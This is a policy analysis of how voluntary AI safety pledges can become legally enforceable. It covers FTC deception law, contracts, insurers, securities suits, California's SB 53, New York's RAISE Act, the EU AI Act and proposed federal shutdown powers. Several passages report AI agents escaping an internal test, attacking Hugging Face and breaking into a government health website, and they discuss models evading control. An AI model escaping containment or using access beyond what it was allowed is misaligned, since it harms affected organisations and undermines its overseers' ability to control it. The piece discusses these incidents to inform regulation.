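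The incentives were easier too. Suppose switching lowers Larch's payoff by 2, and keeping weak encryption lowers it by an expected 6 through stolen data. Switching leaves Larch better off by 4 whether Rowan switches or not. Larch therefore doesn't have to trust Rowan, as it did in the slowdown game, where it also had to catch any cheating quickly. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, so a company that delays also hurts itself. The legal risk is small because each company is changing its own systems, not limiting what it sells.

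Fewer companies promised a date than supported the general idea. On 2 December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle in backing the government's call for the new standards. According to Arab News, the eight companies offered to help others make the change but gave no date for their own. Three days later, two of the eight gave a date. The Accord had needed six signatures, which may partly explain why its first version had no dates.

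The statement also reflects some real coordination. Both companies are keeping their methods secret, although the first to publish would have gained considerable fame. This kind of silence is relatively easy for rivals to maintain, because a published paper would reveal the breach the same day. The companies also consulted the government about what to disclose and when. Clayton welcomed the cooperation and called it essential to national security, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic, OpenAI Vow To Speed Up Encryption Shift On Cyber Risk*.

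The part of the statement about AI models is much vaguer. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They gave no date for finishing that work and no test for whether the safeguards were good enough.

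## How a voluntary pledge can become enforceable

The Accord imposes no fine on companies that break the promise they made on 3 December to hire auditors. They could still be taken to court, because American law punishes some false statements even if the speaker never agreed to a penalty. Contracts, securities law and new statutes can also add consequences that the promise itself does not include.

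### Deception law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and that it mattered to their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive them. The FTC has often used this law against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. The Cato Institute noted that publishing safety commitments could let the agency act against AI developers that break them.

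Suppose a developer called Larch advertises that "an independent auditor checks our safety controls" when it has no auditor. That is a false statement about the present, and a hospital choosing between Larch and a rival may well have relied on it, so the FTC would have a good case against Larch.

The FTC's case is weaker if Larch was more careful. If Larch wrote only that it would hire an auditor by 31 December, the FTC would probably want evidence that Larch never intended to, or that it let customers keep believing the promise after it had abandoned the plan. If the promise appeared only in the White House's post on X, Larch could argue that it had told its customers nothing. And if Larch paid an auditor on 30 December to spend two days reading its policies, the FTC would have to show that customers expected a real examination.

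The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order that makes the company stop and sometimes submit to years of outside assessments. Breaking the order costs more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation. If Larch ignored one requirement for 90 days, it would owe at least $4.5 million. The total can be much larger when a breach affects many customers. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 privacy order.

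The FTC has used this law against sellers of AI products. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and the company agreed to pay $193,000. That case was about claims for what a product could do, not a developer's promise to control a dangerous model.

The FTC may bring a larger case. On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). A senior official told ABC News that the investigation concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was preparing to demand documents and testimony from executives, according to a New York Post report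 cited in Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). AI Central reported that the FTC also planned to question METR, which had audited several of the incidents.

The FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, so it cannot have started as a check on the Accord. It may still cover older promises, such as those in the companies' safety frameworks. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

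Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that obtained the December promises, so he could ask for the auditors' contracts on 1 January. He might not, because Trump sets the administration's AI policy and prefers voluntary measures. The same power can also be used against the states. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*, a presidential order of December 2025 told the FTC to explain how deception law might be used against state rules that make AI alter truthful answers.

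Others can sue without waiting for the FTC. In late September Florida's attorney general sought a temporary court order against OpenAI, arguing that its safeguards were too weak. Walker reported that a public-interest law group sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, calling OpenAI's conduct an unfair business practice. Unfairness is a useful alternative to deception because a plaintiff can rely on the harm itself, even if the company promised nothing.

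### Contracts, insurers and shareholders

Developers could write penalties or expulsion into a contract with one another, as far as American courts and competition law allow. Normally only the parties can enforce a contract, and each might overlook a rival's breach if it expects to need the same favour later. A customer has less reason to be lenient. Larch's hospitals can collect their $1 million for each late incident report by showing the dates of the incident and the report.

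Large customers can use this power to hold a developer to its promises or, if they want fewer restrictions, to punish it for keeping them. In February 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic after a dispute over the limits the company had placed on military use of its models.

A company that makes a false statement to its insurer can lose its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy because its customer, International Control Services, had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check when someone logs in. The customer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer could similarly ask Larch whether an outside auditor tests its models, and refuse to pay after an accident if the answer was false. But this would only work if Larch chose to buy the insurance, because no law requires AI developers to have it.

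Shareholders may have the strongest private claim. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement of an important fact. They do not have to prove the company lied on purpose. Suppose Larch sells 50 million shares at $100 each, and its prospectus falsely says it has outside auditors in every training project. When the truth comes out, the shares fall to $80. If Larch cannot show that something else caused the fall, it could owe $20 a share, or $1 billion.

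Securities law also limits two common defenses. A statute usually protects companies' honest forecasts, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the company does not hold it or leaves out facts that undermine it. If Larch's prospectus stated "we believe our controls are robust" after its own safety team had reported the opposite, the word "believe", which the Accord's signatories also used in their main commitment, might not protect the company from liability.

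According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. If its offering documents misdescribed its safety work, buyers could sue. Suing a company that listed years ago over its everyday statements is harder, because investors normally have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague self-praise, such as "we take safety seriously".

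No frontier developer is publicly known to have paid damages through any of these private routes for breaking a safety promise. Each route compensates a customer, an insurer or an investor, but the people a runaway model might hurt have usually bought nothing from its developer. Specific promises also create more liability than vague ones, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove the specifics.

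### Laws that copied the pledges

A legislature can deal with that problem by making the promise compulsory. California, New York and the European Union have all done this with the safety frameworks that companies once published voluntarily.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Largest penalty | Can officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
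| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general enforces the penalties (TechBriefly, 2025). Anthropic supported the bill because it made official what many companies were already doing, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025).

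This makes Larch's own published commitments legally binding. If its framework says it will hold back any model that escapes a test environment more than once in 1,000 trials, releasing such a model would break the law. Rowan's framework might say only that the company will "consider" delaying such a model, in which case Rowan could release it legally. The stricter company takes on more legal risk, which it can reduce by publishing a looser framework with a justification.

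The Midas Project tested this route in February 2026 by accusing OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading. The Midas Project could make the accusation only because SB 53 had made following the framework a legal duty, but an ambiguous sentence in the framework was still hard to enforce.

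The fine is also small. A developer earning $20 billion a year takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, and it could owe up to $600 million under the EU's rules.

Much of what went wrong in 2026 fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law mostly covers incidents that cause deaths, injuries or a catastrophe (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it under this law.

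The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*. The final law drops the prohibition and has the smaller fines shown in the table, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

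The European Union combined a law with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signing the code is optional, but the law applies to all these developers, so a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other way.

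Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code. The company now called SpaceXAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Nvidia and the Chinese developers were not on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025. When Mistral signed, it had never published the framework it promised at Seoul. The code lets companies give their full frameworks to the Commission privately, so Mistral may since have written one that outsiders cannot read.

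The Commission can fine a developer and restrict, withdraw or recall its model, but it has had these powers for only four months. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Hugging Face attack revealed limits in the reporting duty. Unless regulators interpret this duty according to its purpose, similar incidents may go unreported. The Act lets European regulators share what they learn with American regulators, which could help where state laws have no equivalent duty.

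### Who could block a model

In June, US officials used export controls to stop Anthropic's models because they had no law designed for that purpose. Several proposals would create one.

| Proposal | Who could block a model? | When? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The federal government, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, in the July version | House bill, revised in November |
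| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft in the House |
| MONITOR Act | The Commerce Department's regulator, by refusing approval | Before any release of an advanced model | Senate bill |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | When a model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | Shown to lawmakers |
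| California's proposals | State officials, subject to court review | When there is compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Recommendations |
| Australia's planned regulator | Nobody named so far | Not stated | Announced without a draft law |

The biggest difference between the federal bills is what happens if the regulator does nothing. Suppose Larch wants to release a model on 1 March, but overworked officials need 20 more days to decide whether it is safe. Under the licensing system in the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced, Larch would have to wait for approval. Under the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, Larch could release the model unless officials had enough evidence of an imminent catastrophe by 1 March, so the public would bear the risk while officials finished their review.

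A power over releases would also have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model's development as well as its release, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before any internal or external use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. The Act would also let the federal testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, which Amodei had asked for in September and the Accord left out.

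The FRONTIER Act stays closest to the companies' existing pledges. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Each developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Unlike the Accord's signatories, developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years would face a separate assessment by a government-licensed organisation. That organisation would judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, so Larch could no longer pass just because a weak monitor had worked as designed.

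Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico revealed in October, is narrower. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only a judge in Washington, D.C., could suspend a model, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control, and no other federal agency could step in. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's.

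The blogger Zvi called the draft unacceptable in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post he wrote before reading the full text. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Bullock added that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they expected a president to abuse them, which is a fair concern for any of these bills. A judge would protect a company from a political grudge, but would need time to understand the evidence while a dangerous model was running.

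California's proposals handle this trade-off differently. A shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed.

The state would also set minimum safety standards itself, which would stop Rowan from gaining an advantage by writing a looser framework than Larch. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the standards would apply during training as well as after release, and California could cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The state can build on two new laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry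 of AI auditors with rules on their independence.

Australia's plan came from an incident in which OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. The government announced on 10 November that frontier companies operating there would have six duties, with "significant penalties" for breaches, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the duties, such as publishing a framework and allowing independent evaluation, resemble what companies had already promised at summits. Fast incident reporting would be mandatory. A parliamentary committee had recommended limits on using voluntarily disclosed information against a company, but the announcement did not mention them. Without such limits, companies may report only the minimum.

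None of this is certain to become law. Even if it does, most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although the emergency orders would come much sooner. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would start in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues reported in November that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own about a year before that, by the summer of 2027.

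Trump could also veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if all members vote. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, had not joined the revised version.

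California may move first. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin writes that the state's legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to carry the proposals forward. Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks companies could not move their researchers out of the state quickly enough to escape it, and considers a court challenge a bigger threat to the plan than Congress.

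### Do pledges help or hinder the law?

Defenders of voluntary pledges often describe them as preparation for law, and safety frameworks are a good example. Sixteen companies promised them at Seoul in May 2024, and California made them compulsory 16 months later. By then the document already existed, and legislators knew companies could produce it. In May 2026 Illinois lawmakers passed a similar law, endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, that added outside audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that each state law raises the minimum that safety campaigners will accept from Congress.

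A pledge can also divide an industry by giving the companies that keep it a reason to support a law binding the others. Once Larch has paid for an auditor, it is at a disadvantage until Rowan has to pay for one too, so it may support a law that requires this. The companies that signed the Accord could be in that position in January.

Critics argue that pledges delay or weaken law. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports Senator Schiff's argument that profit and competition make voluntary safeguards hard to sustain. If he is right, waiting to see whether they work mostly wastes time. AI Central worried that the Accord would weaken any later law because its signatories "will have pre-written the rules".

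The evidence that voluntary pledges delayed legislation is weak. Congress had still not passed a federal AI safety law more than three years after the first White House pledges, but Trump opposed strict regulation and Congress was divided, so it might not have passed one without the pledges either. The evidence that pledges weakened legislation is clearer. In 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, a way to shut models down and clearer liability for harm. The compromise that followed, SB 53, mainly required transparency. New York Governor Hochul then used SB 53 to cut back her state's bill. In both states, the enacted law was close to what the leading companies already did.

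California wrote only the procedural half of the Seoul promise into law. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework, but a company must withhold a dangerous model only if its own current framework requires it to.

A series of accidents revived the tougher ideas. Newsom's September order asked for a kill switch and outside evaluators, measures he had vetoed two years earlier. CalMatters traced the order to public alarm about AI agents that had escaped and attacked other companies. Voluntary practice also helped, because METR had, or would soon have, staff inside Anthropic, and legislators could point to a working example.

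Pledges therefore seem to speed up laws that copy them and to give opponents a reason to resist laws that go further. That makes a company's lobbying a better guide than its pledges to which laws it will support. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". By October it was showing Congress a draft that would override some state laws, and Bullock considered the draft weaker than the main bill already proposed.
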